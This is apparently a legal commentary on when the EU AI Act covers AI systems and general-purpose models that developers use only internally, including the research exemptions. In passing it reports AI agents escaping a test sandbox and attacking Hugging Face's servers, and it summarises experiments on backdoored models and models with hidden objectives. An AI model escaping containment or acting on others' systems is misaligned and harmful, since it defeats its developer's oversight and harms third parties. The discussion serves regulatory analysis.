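The clearest basis for applying the Act to a system used only by its maker is in the definitions in Article 3. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

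The staff assistant seems to fit, because its developer built it and gave it to employees, some of them in Dublin, for the programming work it was meant to do. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making something available. He also points out that the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on who provides the inputs or uses the outputs, so a system without outside users still counts.

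Under the Act, a developer can supply an AI system to itself, because the words "for own use" would have no effect if supply always needed a second party. A court is also unlikely to let a company avoid the Act by leaving an internal tool unbranded, though the wording gives some support to the argument that a company whose tool is known only by a code name has not put it into service "under its own name or trademark".

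Pistillo also tries a more ambitious reading, in which internal use counts as placing a system on the market. The Act's definition, taken from product law, covers supply for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's guide to product law describes a commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as one. On this reading, a company that gives its staff a coding agent has placed the agent on the market.

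Pistillo himself doubts this reading. It may not fit the natural meaning of the phrase, and it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, since the second would add only uses outside business. He also notes that one definition refers to use "in the Union" and the other to use "on the Union market", which suggests that legislators meant different things. The Commission's example of the staff computers gives the reading some support. The dispute hardly matters for AI systems, because the Act already covers those put into service for their maker's own use.

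### The maker as deployer

A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority. The definition does not exclude the company that built the system, so Pistillo concludes that a developer can be both provider and deployer.

A law adopted shortly after he wrote supports him. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power to supervise most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. That power extends to deployers of those systems only "when they are also the provider" or belong to the same group. The quoted words would be unnecessary if a provider could never be a deployer.

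The deployer is less obvious when a foreign developer has staff in Europe. The developer is the more natural candidate, because employees normally use work tools under their employer's authority, though Pistillo suggests that the staff themselves could qualify.

### Output used in the Union

The Act can also apply to a system that nobody in the Union operates, if people there use its output. One of the Act's recitals lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. Pistillo thinks the Act could cover, for example, a foreign developer that runs a system abroad to speed up its AI research and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them.

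The research model is a harder case. Only American staff use its output directly, and European customers use a different model that it helped to build. If such indirect use were enough, the Act would also apply to an American factory that used AI to design a part for export to Germany. A court would probably require a closer link. But a developer could create one without much thought, for instance by sending a colleague in Dublin a report written by the research model to use in their work.

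Another difficulty is that a company becomes a provider only by placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and using its own system counts as putting it into service only if the use is "in the Union". A developer that uses the research model solely in the United States has arguably done neither, so it would not be a provider even if the report reached Dublin. It would still be a deployer, because the definition of a deployer has no location requirement. The distinction matters because most of the Act's duties fall on providers.

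### Staff in Dublin, servers in the United States

Pistillo finds it unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". If the staff assistant runs in a data centre in Virginia and saves its code there, the developer could argue that it supplied and used the system in the United States, and that the Dublin engineers merely connect to it from Ireland.

The better view is that a system is used where the person using it is, not where its servers are. The Commission's guide ties putting into service to the end user's first use within the Union, and an engineer in Dublin is in the Union wherever the servers are. Pistillo himself cites staff access in EU offices as an example of own use in the Union. A test based on server location would also be easy to evade, since a developer could serve all of Europe from Virginia.

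The Act probably applies whatever the company's legal structure, though the structure may change which provision brings the system under it. If the engineers work for an Irish subsidiary, the American parent is arguably supplying the system to a separate deployer rather than using it itself. The definition of putting into service covers that too. The subsidiary is also a deployer established in the Union, and for such deployers the Act sets no limit on where the system was developed. Even if a court placed the use in Virginia, the engineers in Dublin would still be using the assistant's output, namely its code.

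So the staff assistant appears to be in scope on several grounds, unless a research exemption applies. Ending the Dublin office's access might not take it out of scope, because engineers there could still run code the assistant wrote for their American colleagues.

### What an internal system owes

Although Pistillo has doubts, his summary describes a "clear-cut rule" that making a system available in the EU triggers the Act. Even if courts accept all his readings, the Act imposes few duties on an ordinary internal system, because it bans only certain practices and puts heavy duties only on systems it classes as high-risk. The Omnibus changed several of the Act's dates.

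| Rule | Internal systems affected | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including emotion recognition at work | Any in scope | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy of staff | Any in scope | 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Mainly those that generate images, video or audio | 2 December 2026 |
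| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, for example | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | Safety components of medical devices, for example | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The Act's bans also apply inside a company. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in workplaces as a prohibited practice, so a developer generally could not use its own system to read its employees' emotions.

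The ban that starts in December 2026 could also affect internal systems. Under the Omnibus, a company may not put a system into service if generating the forbidden material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the system is not intended to generate such material. A helpful-only image generator could fall under the ban if staff in the Union used it. The recitals mention usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, so limiting access to a few vetted employees might be enough, but neither the recitals nor the new article settles this.

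The literacy duty is mild. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the staff assistant, some training for the engineers would probably be enough. The duty does not limit what the system may do.

Providers must also mark text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The Omnibus gives them until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems they placed on the market before 2 August 2026, but it does not mention systems they had only put into service. Read literally, it gives companies no extra time for their internal systems, which may well be an oversight.

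### Hiring as a high-risk use

The Act's substantial duties apply to high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, document their systems, meet standards for training data, provide for human oversight and report serious incidents.

A company that builds its own AI agent to screen CVs or manage performance takes on a provider's obligations, according to the Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm note. As the deployer, it must also tell the people concerned about the AI and assign competent staff to oversee it. Leaving the final decision to a manager does not remove these obligations, because a system can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

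Companies have until 2 December 2027 to prepare. A hiring system already in service by then remains exempt until its design changes significantly, which may not take long for an internal system that the company constantly revises.

### Whether AI research is on the list

A system that does AI research has these duties only if its intended purpose matches a use the Act lists. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, do not bind anyone, but they set out how the Commission reads the list. Annex III covers eight areas:

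- biometrics;
- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and the management of workers;
- essential private and public services;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Only specified uses within these areas count, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. The list does not include AI research or programming. The Commission can add uses through secondary legislation, but only under conditions the Act sets.

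The listed use that comes closest is critical infrastructure, which includes some digital infrastructure. A research system might manage part of a large data centre. But the listing covers only safety components, a term the Omnibus has narrowed. A component qualifies only if it serves to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for performance optimisation or automation normally do not qualify. An agent that schedules training runs would almost certainly not qualify, but one that controls a data centre's fire protection might.

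The employment category could also apply. If managers used the research model to rate the researchers, that would be a listed use, but using it to design experiments and write training code would not.

The staff assistant could become high-risk because of how its developer describes it. If the developer's documents present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A developer that tells employees to use the assistant for any task at work might therefore have a high-risk system, since the personnel department could use it to sift CVs. The developer should avoid this problem if all its documents describe the assistant as a programming tool, but a line forbidding high-risk uses would not help if other documents encouraged them.

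The Commission probably had commercial products in mind here, since most of the documents it mentions, such as terms of service and sales material, are written for customers. An internal tool may have only a short guide for staff. But its developer controls who uses it and can see what they use it for, and so has less excuse for a vague description.

### What scope adds without listed uses

If neither system has a listed use, the high-risk rules do not require its developer to assess whether it could sabotage research, help someone steal model weights or break into another company's servers. The duty to report serious incidents under those rules also would not apply if the staff assistant did what the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Other duties tied to the underlying model might apply.

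Oddly, if a report written by the research model made its developer a deployer under the Act through the output route, the developer would have to support the AI literacy of the American staff who operate the model, but would have hardly any other duties.

Because the system is in scope, the AI Office supervises it. To enforce the Act, the Office can demand information, order a company to give it access to a system and inspect business premises in the Union, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can also impose fines, and penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day a company fails to cooperate. Its inspectors have no power to visit a server in Virginia, but an order for access might still cover the system running there. These powers are strong, but they exist to enforce the Act's obligations, few of which apply to the staff assistant.

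A possible drawback is that the more clearly the Act covers internal systems, the more easily a developer can argue that the Act, as a harmonising law, bars Ireland from adding safety duties for the staff assistant.

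## When an unreleased general-purpose model counts as placed on the EU market

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the AI systems that contain them. Most of its duties for systems depend on what the system is for, so the system rules require little for the staff assistant and the research model. Its duties for models apply however the model is used, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. If the model duties cover an unreleased model, its developer has to do much that the system rules do not require.

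Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A model has systemic risk if it could cause large-scale harm and is among the most advanced models or has an equivalent impact. Its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The European Commission estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros, so a leading developer's best model will normally exceed the threshold.

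All of these duties presuppose that the developer has placed the model on the market, or will do so.

### What the articles cover

Article 2(1)(a) lists two triggers for AI systems, placing on the market and putting into service, but mentions only the first for general-purpose models. The definition of a provider in Article 3(3) likewise refers to putting "the AI system" into service, not the model. Neither provision mentions internal use of a model.

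The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This could mean models that engineers are still developing, or finished models that they use to develop other things. If the exclusion covers finished models, it closely fits the research model.

But the exception lasts only until the developer places the model on the market, so it does not help determine when that happens. If internal use can count as placing, the exception ends when that use begins, but if only release counts, a developer that never releases a model can rely on the exception indefinitely.

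### Recital 97

The recitals of an EU law are numbered paragraphs, placed before the articles, that explain its reasons and terms. Recital 97 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and five of its statements are relevant to internal use.

It begins in line with the articles: the duties for model providers should apply once the models are on the market.

The recital then extends this to a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system. If the provider makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties for models should "continue to apply" alongside those for systems. This is a legal fiction, since the model counts as placed on the market even if nobody outside the company receives it. Own use in the Union counts as putting a system into service, so a developer that gives its Dublin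 engineers a coding agent built on its own model has, on this wording, placed that model on the market.

As an exception, the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and that the rights of natural persons (individuals, as opposed to companies) are not affected. A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings might meet both conditions. One that ranks job applicants would fail the second, because it affects the applicants' rights.

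Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to their obligations. "Always" conflicts with "in any case not", and the recital does not make clear which prevails. The European Commission resolved the conflict by adding a third condition to the exception, that the model has no systemic risk. If that is right, developers cannot use the exception for the models that worry critics most. A developer could reply that "always" applies only to models already on the market, so it does not help decide whether an internal model is on the market.

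Finally, the recital limits the research exception in Article 3(63) to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, although the article does not contain the word "sole". If courts follow the recital, a model that staff use for both research and ordinary office work would lose the exception.

### The Commission's guidelines

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the duties for general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law-firm summary, lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. Most involve a customer or the public, such as offering the model through a software library, an API, a public catalogue, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app, or copying it onto a customer's own computers.

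In the Commission's last example, a model counts as placed on the market even if the model itself has no customers. This applies when the provider uses it for internal processes that either are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of natural persons in the Union. The example follows the recital, which exempts internal use only when neither condition is met.

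Still, the guidelines go further than the recital. Under the recital, building the model into a system counts as placing it on the market, and failing a condition only removes an exception. The guidelines list some internal use as itself an example of placing on the market, and they cover models built into the provider's own systems in a separate passage. A provider could therefore place a model on the market without putting any system into service. The recital does not quite support that step, because exempting harmless internal use does not imply that all other internal use amounts to placing on the market.

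The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that ignores the internal-process example therefore risks an investigation, though a court might later side with the developer.

### The argument for covering internal models

Andrš and Pistillo both argue that the Act can apply to a model that its developer never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, begins with the role of OpenAI's internal-only research model in the Hugging Face attack. She warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house. She thinks the question is especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves without human help, because developers would often use such systems internally.

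Pistillo argues, among other things, that his broad definition of placing on the market, which includes supply for use in the provider's own business, also applies to models. Whether courts accept that definition hardly matters for systems, but it could determine whether an unreleased model counts as placed on the market. The Commission's internal-process example supports him, though he has the same doubts about the definition for models as for systems.

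He finds the route through Recital 97 more persuasive. Developers usually want their most capable models for internal work, and these are general-purpose models. To be useful, a model also needs tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, is a coding agent built on the company's Gemini models, and Google has reported using it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the Gemini models. Under the recital, the model counts as placed on the market once the developer puts such a system into service internally.

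On this view, few working models stay outside the Act, since developers normally build a model into a system before release. Pistillo also suggests, more speculatively, that legislators may have seen no need to write "putting into service" into the model rules because the recital already covered it, which would explain why the second trigger in the European Parliament's draft disappeared. The negotiators may equally have dropped it because they did not want it.

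Pistillo's last argument is that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's weaker internal systems while missing its strongest. But the articles do not require that result, because a system can be within scope, as the staff assistant appears to be, even if the model it contains is not. The narrower gap is that the developer would escape the duties on systemic risk, which deal with dangers that the rules for systems mostly ignore. Pistillo acknowledges that lighter treatment of models might be deliberate, since two commentators on the Act describe the duties for models as a light version of those for systems.

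### The literal reading

Zhang Ying gives the opposing reading in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come within the law's sight", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. She reads the definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market together, and concludes that the duties on documentation, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity apply only once a model is placed on the market. In her view, they therefore did not cover the OpenAI research model, which the company never intended to release.

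Zhang calls this result a structural gap, which she attributes to lawmakers who pictured a finished, static model. Developers now usually build frontier models by continually improving existing ones, so a model still under development may already have all the abilities of a finished product. The Commission could classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, but Zhang sees substantial room for dispute over whether the provider's duties would then cover tests the provider runs before placing the model on the market.

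The main weakness of her analysis is that it omits Recital 97. A defender of the literal reading has to explain the recital, and can partly do so. The sentence about building a model into a system has an obvious use apart from internal deployment. It prevents a company that sells a chatbot, but never the model inside it, from claiming that only the chatbot is on the market. The phrase "continue to apply" also fits a model that was already subject to obligations before the company built it into a system.

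The exception for internal processes is stronger evidence that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. If it never did, the exception would be unnecessary, and its conditions even more so. Legislators sometimes add unnecessary words to reassure companies, but they do not usually make that reassurance depend on whether a process is essential.

### How much weight a recital can carry

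The Court of Justice accepts that a recital can help to interpret a rule, and Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, for this. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he cites a line of cases in which the Court held that a recital cannot override the articles. He uses them to reject a reading of Recital 109 that would exempt more research models than the articles do. A developer could use the same cases against his reading of Recital 97.

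So the dispute depends on whether Recital 97 explains the articles or adds to them. It could plausibly be an explanation, because Article 3 defines placing on the market as a first commercial supply, paid or free, and the Act does not define "supply". A company that gives its European staff a model to work with is, in a loose sense, supplying it for use in a business.

The objection is that the same sentence of Article 2 gives systems two triggers, placing on the market and putting into service, but gives models only the first. If putting a system into service automatically places its model on the market, models in effect acquire the second trigger, which legislators withheld from them. A legal fiction that can expose a company to fines would normally belong in an article. The broad definition of placing on the market avoids this objection because it rests on the article's own words, but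 the same definition must then apply to systems, where it makes "putting into service" nearly redundant.

When staff in the Union use a model at work, the reading that covers it seems somewhat stronger. The recital addresses almost exactly this situation, its exception would make little sense under the other reading, and the wording of Article 3 allows it. But a court could reasonably limit the duties to models with outside users.

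The broad reading, which counts internal use as placing a model on the market, would sometimes work against the regulator. According to Freshfields, a model placed on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, while a later one must comply at once. On the broad reading, if staff in Dublin began using a model in July 2025 and customers received it that September, its provider could claim the extra two years.

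### The four cases under each reading

| Case | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Partner-only model | Covered once a partner gets it for use in the Union | The same |
| Staff assistant | Model not covered, though the system may be | Model covered once staff in the Union use it |
| Research model | Not covered | Probably not covered, with one argument for coverage |
| Test model | Not covered | Not covered during testing; disputed after an escape |

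On either reading, a developer places a model on the market when it supplies the model to selected partners for use on the Union market, regardless of how many partners there are or whether they pay. A developer that deals only with partners outside the Union may still be covered. Under the guidelines, as Freshfields describes them, if a partner abroad builds the model into a system and sells that system in the Union, the developer is generally still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded such use. It is less clear whether giving outsiders access purely to test a model counts as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

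Restricting access to chosen partners does not exempt a model from the Act, but it may help the developer comply. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, which discusses Anthropic's handling of Mythos, notes that guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted use.

European officials at first had little insight into Mythos, even though EU law covered it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model without obtaining access to it. A Commission spokesman would not confirm that it had asked for access. The only public body that had tested Mythos directly was the British AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU.

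The choice of reading matters most for the staff assistant. On the broad reading, its developer placed the model on the market when it put the assistant into service for the Dublin engineers. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents, even though the rules for AI systems require little more than some staff training. The exception for internal processes would not cover this case, at least on the Commission's interpretation.

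The developer of a less capable model could try to use the exception, and the outcome would depend on what "essential" means. An assistant that writes most of the code for a commercial product looks essential to providing that product. However, when OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model in 2026, its internal work slowed but did not stop. A company can usually argue that its engineers would manage without the tool, though more slowly. If "essential" meant that the product could not exist without the model, almost every assistant would be exempt.

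On the literal reading, the developer has no model duties for an assistant whose model never leaves the company. But the internal model may be a version of one that customers already have. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model throughout its development, sale and use, so an internal copy with the safeguards removed probably shares the legal status of the public version. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, part of the incident would fall under the Act even on the literal reading.

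It is easier to conclude that the research model has not been placed on the market. Its developer uses it only in the United States and so has not put the system into service in the Union, which means Recital 97 does not treat the model as placed on the market. The rule covering foreign systems whose output people use in the Union does not change this, because it applies to providers and deployers of AI systems and does not mention models. Sending a report written by the research model to Dublin might bring the system under the Act, but would not place the model on the market.

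The remaining argument relies on the Commission's guidelines. If the research model generates training data for a product sold in Europe, the developer is using it in an internal process that may well be essential to that product. This fits the Commission's example when the example is read alone. But the example appears in a list of ways to make a model available on the Union market, and this model never reaches that market. The guidelines mention "the Union" in connection with the people whose rights a process affects, so it is unclear whether a European customer for the finished product is enough. A court would probably require a closer connection, for the same reason that selling parts in Germany does not bring the Ohio press that made them under European machinery law.

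Even the broadest reading of "placed on the EU market" excludes a model used entirely outside Europe to build other models, which is one of the arrangements critics fear most. The model could be covered if the developer gave one engineer in Dublin regular access to it.

### Models that escape from tests

The test model appears to fall outside the duties under both readings, because its developer is still finding out what it can do. Engineers may have made it part of a system by connecting it to tools, but they have not yet put that system into service for its intended purpose. The Act also has exemptions for research and for testing before release.

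Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report of October 2026, quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But the official said that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The report adds that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and it predicts legal disputes.

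The official's position is hard to derive from the text. Placing a model on the market requires a supply in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplies a model that breaks out. An escape that exposes Europeans' personal data would affect their rights, which is one of the conditions in the internal-process example. But that condition applies to processes the provider uses the model for, and OpenAI was not using its models to attack Hugging Face. A better argument might be that a model acting on other companies' computers is no longer engaged solely in research. That would remove the research exception, but the model still would not have been placed on the market.

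Another problem is that if duties begin only when a model escapes, the duty to assess its risks comes too late to help prevent the escape. Reporting the incident, correcting its effects and answering the regulator's questions would still be useful.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said more generally that the Act's rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). That is true of a model that its provider eventually places on the market, but it does not settle whether the rules cover a model that is never placed on the market.

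The Commission may soon have to decide whether internal use places a model on the market. According to Punto Informatico, it is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that their AI agents caused. So far the AI Office has asked companies for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. As of mid-October 2026, no court had ruled on the question, and the Commission had announced no formal decision on it.

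## The EU AI Act's exemptions for research and development

A developer may claim that the AI Act exempts its work as research, even if its internal use of a system or model in the Union would otherwise bring that system or model under the Act. Article 2 has two research exemptions, which are easy to confuse.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if their makers "specifically developed" them for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on timing rather than purpose. It covers research, testing and development work on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

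Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, for example, built a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, to study how the animal's brain, body and surroundings produce its behaviour. Article 2(6) would keep such a model outside the Act even while scientists use it. The developer of a commercial coding assistant cannot rely on Article 2(6), but under Article 2(8) training and testing the assistant does not trigger the Act before the developer supplies it to customers or staff.

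The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but left both exemptions as they were.

### The conditions for scientific research

Pistillo reads the word "specifically" in Article 2(6) to mean that the developer must have built the system for science from the start, so a general-purpose model that a company later assigns to scientific work would not qualify. But the article refers to systems "or" models, and Pistillo thinks this wording could allow a laboratory to build a purely scientific system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. Another chapter in the same legal commentary takes a different view.

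The word "sole" excludes systems with mixed purposes. If researchers also use their scientific system to write marketing copy, the exemption no longer applies. Pistillo cites Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, who argue that a public release probably ends the exemption too, because science is unlikely to be its only purpose.

Using an AI system for research is not enough to exempt it from the Act. Under Recital 25, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, any system that may be used for research and development should remain subject to the Act unless it meets the conditions of Article 2(6).

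Recital 109 is broader and would exempt people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties on model providers. Using a model for science would be enough to qualify, whatever its developer had built it for. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot override an article.

The strict conditions also affect universities. Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that the Act's obligations could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than expected. If a court read Article 2(6) narrowly to bring a large company's research model under the Act, it would have to apply the same reading to a doctoral student's model.

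### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define "scientific research and development". Pistillo notes that the term may cover only scientific projects in other fields, not research on AI itself. In his main argument, however, he accepts that some AI research is scientific and tries to distinguish it from research that serves a product.

Pistillo takes this distinction from Recital 25, under which the Act should not apply to "product-oriented" research, testing and development before the resulting system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption is temporary, unlike the one Article 2(6) gives to science. He concludes that the Act covers a system built to do product-oriented research once its developer puts it into service.

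The recital supports Pistillo's reading only indirectly, because its sentence about product-oriented research concerns research on AI systems, while Pistillo applies the distinction to AI systems that do the research. Still, the legislators presumably used the word "scientific" to exclude some research, and a company's research on its next product is the obvious candidate.

### The comparison with chemicals law

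Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product research using the definitions in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research and development means experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of the substance a year. Product and process orientated research means any scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further.

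Under the European Chemicals Agency's guidance, scientific research includes laboratory experiments and diagnostic tests on samples, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or improving it in a full-scale factory. Conditions are controlled if the people responsible have taken steps to limit human and environmental exposure, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle the substance and by collecting the waste.

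Pistillo derives two tests from these rules. The test of scale is whether the research takes place under controlled conditions and in laboratory quantities. The test of purpose is whether it aims to produce knowledge or a product. Under the purpose test, AI research would be product-oriented if it makes models more capable or improves a company's AI products or training methods. His examples are a way to use training processors more efficiently and a training method that fixes weaknesses in current systems.

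Scale is the weaker of the two tests. Pistillo acknowledges that scientific projects can be very large. Some 3,000 authors signed one team's paper announcing the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and that work was clearly not product development. Advanced AI may be most useful to science in projects of this size, and the EU treaties commit the Union to strengthening its scientific base. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same argument, accepts that the Commission may decide to count such large projects as scientific research.

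The one-tonne limit also has no natural equivalent in AI. Quantity matters in chemistry partly because a small amount of a substance can usually reach only a few people, but anyone who obtains a copy of a small model can run it on many computers. A limit on training compute, the obvious substitute, would therefore not limit exposure in the same way. The requirement of controlled conditions seems more useful for AI. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate scientific research lightly because an accident does less damage when the experiment is contained.

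A project's purpose is hard to judge because the knowledge it produces often ends up in products. Pistillo gives the example of an AI system that discovers a new way for models to learn, and whose developer then bases its next generation of models on the discovery. When the system started work, it may have been unclear whether the project was science or product development.

REACH exempts scientific research from some obligations, whereas Article 2(6) exempts a system from the AI Act entirely. That is a reason to be at least as strict as REACH about what qualifies for the exemption.

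### The broader notion in data-protection law

By contrast, Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research. It does not mention scale. Under that interpretation, much of the work of an AI company's research department would count as scientific research.

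Pistillo lists Michèle Finck's article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025) among the works that draw parallels between the AI Act and the GDPR, and cites it again when he argues that the Act does not exempt every system used for research. These points are compatible, because a court could adopt the GDPR's broad meaning of "scientific research" and still refuse the exemption to a system that its developer had not built specifically and solely for such research.

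Another reason for caution about the GDPR comparison is that the GDPR still applies to research. It relaxes some rules but requires safeguards for the people whose data researchers use, so a broad definition of research removes less protection under the GDPR than it would under the AI Act.

Neither comparison binds a court, and the Commission may settle some of these points in guidance. Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission announcement, the requests concern Articles 2(6) and 2(8), and pre-clinical research in particular. Guidance on pre-clinical research would help medical researchers more than AI companies.

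### A model trained to misbehave

AI researchers sometimes train a model to have a fault so that they can study it. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories. In one experiment that Pistillo cites, researchers gave a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and then put it through safety training to see whether the behaviour survived. In another, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then audited it.

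The clearest AI case for Article 2(6) is a model that researchers build only for an experiment on how faults arise or persist in models, and keep under controlled conditions. Pistillo also applies the exemption to models built for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs. For instance, OpenAI trained models with no commercial value, similar to its outdated GPT-2 but with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their internal workings easier to separate.

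Researchers often train an existing model further. The altered copy probably counts as specifically developed for science, since science was the only reason for the further training. But the Commission considers a model to be the same model throughout its development, sale and use, which could support the opposite conclusion.

The other complication is that a company may hope the experiment will eventually make its products safer. Pistillo answers that such research does not aim directly at products. This seems right, because companies could hardly ever rely on the exemption if any hope of commercial benefit defeated it. But if engineers run the same experiment to decide whether a particular model is ready for sale, they are testing a product, and only Article 2(8) can exempt that work.

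### A model that designs its successor

The case for exempting the research model under Article 2(6) is much weaker. Its developer probably built it as a general-purpose model, not specifically for science, and staff may also use it for other work. Designing the next commercial model is also highly product-oriented research.

The exemption depends on why the developer built the system and put it into service, and this developer uses the research model to build something it will sell. That is so even if, as the developer might argue, an individual experiment on better ways to train networks is basic computer science of the kind universities publish.

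Article 2(8) does not exempt a research model that its developer has already put into service and uses to build a successor. It exempts the developer's work on the successor until the successor goes on the market or into service. If it also exempted the research model, any AI tool would be exempt as long as a company used it to build other AI products. That would contradict the recital's statement that systems used for research remain covered by the Act.

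The developer would have a better argument for the exemption if the research model were improving itself. An unfinished model that helps write its own training code is both the tool and the thing under development, so the company could claim that development never ended. Kwon and Casper warn that an unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment could let companies avoid all obligations for working internal systems. A model that its developer never declares finished would be an extreme example.

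The exemptions matter only if the research model, or a report it has written, reaches Dublin, which would bring the developer under the Act. Article 2(6) probably does not apply, but if it did, it would cover the report as well as the model, because it exempts a system's output.

### A test that reaches the internet

The test model is not a scientific system under Article 2(6) if its developer is evaluating a future product. OpenAI's unreleased research model is less clear, but a company that develops a model to advance its own commercial AI work would struggle to show a solely scientific purpose. The test model's main protection is therefore Article 2(8), which covers even dangerous testing if it happens before the model is placed on the market or put into service.

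Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so whether it still covered the July evaluation depends on whether the evaluation became such testing once the agents left their sandbox, the isolated test environment.

*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article written for the health sector, explains that "testing in real-world conditions" under the Act means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and verify that a system conforms to the Act. The rules for this testing were designed for high-risk systems. Recital 141, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, lists participants' informed consent among the safeguards. In July 2026 the European Union extended the rules from the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to systems connected with regulated products such as medical devices.

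On a technical reading, an escape does not count as testing in real-world conditions, because the developer planned a simulated test, nobody outside the company agreed to take part, and a hacking exercise is not a way of checking a high-risk system. The exemption would therefore still apply even while the agents were running code on another company's servers. Oddly, a developer would lose the exemption by carefully arranging a trial with volunteers but keep it after failing to contain its model.

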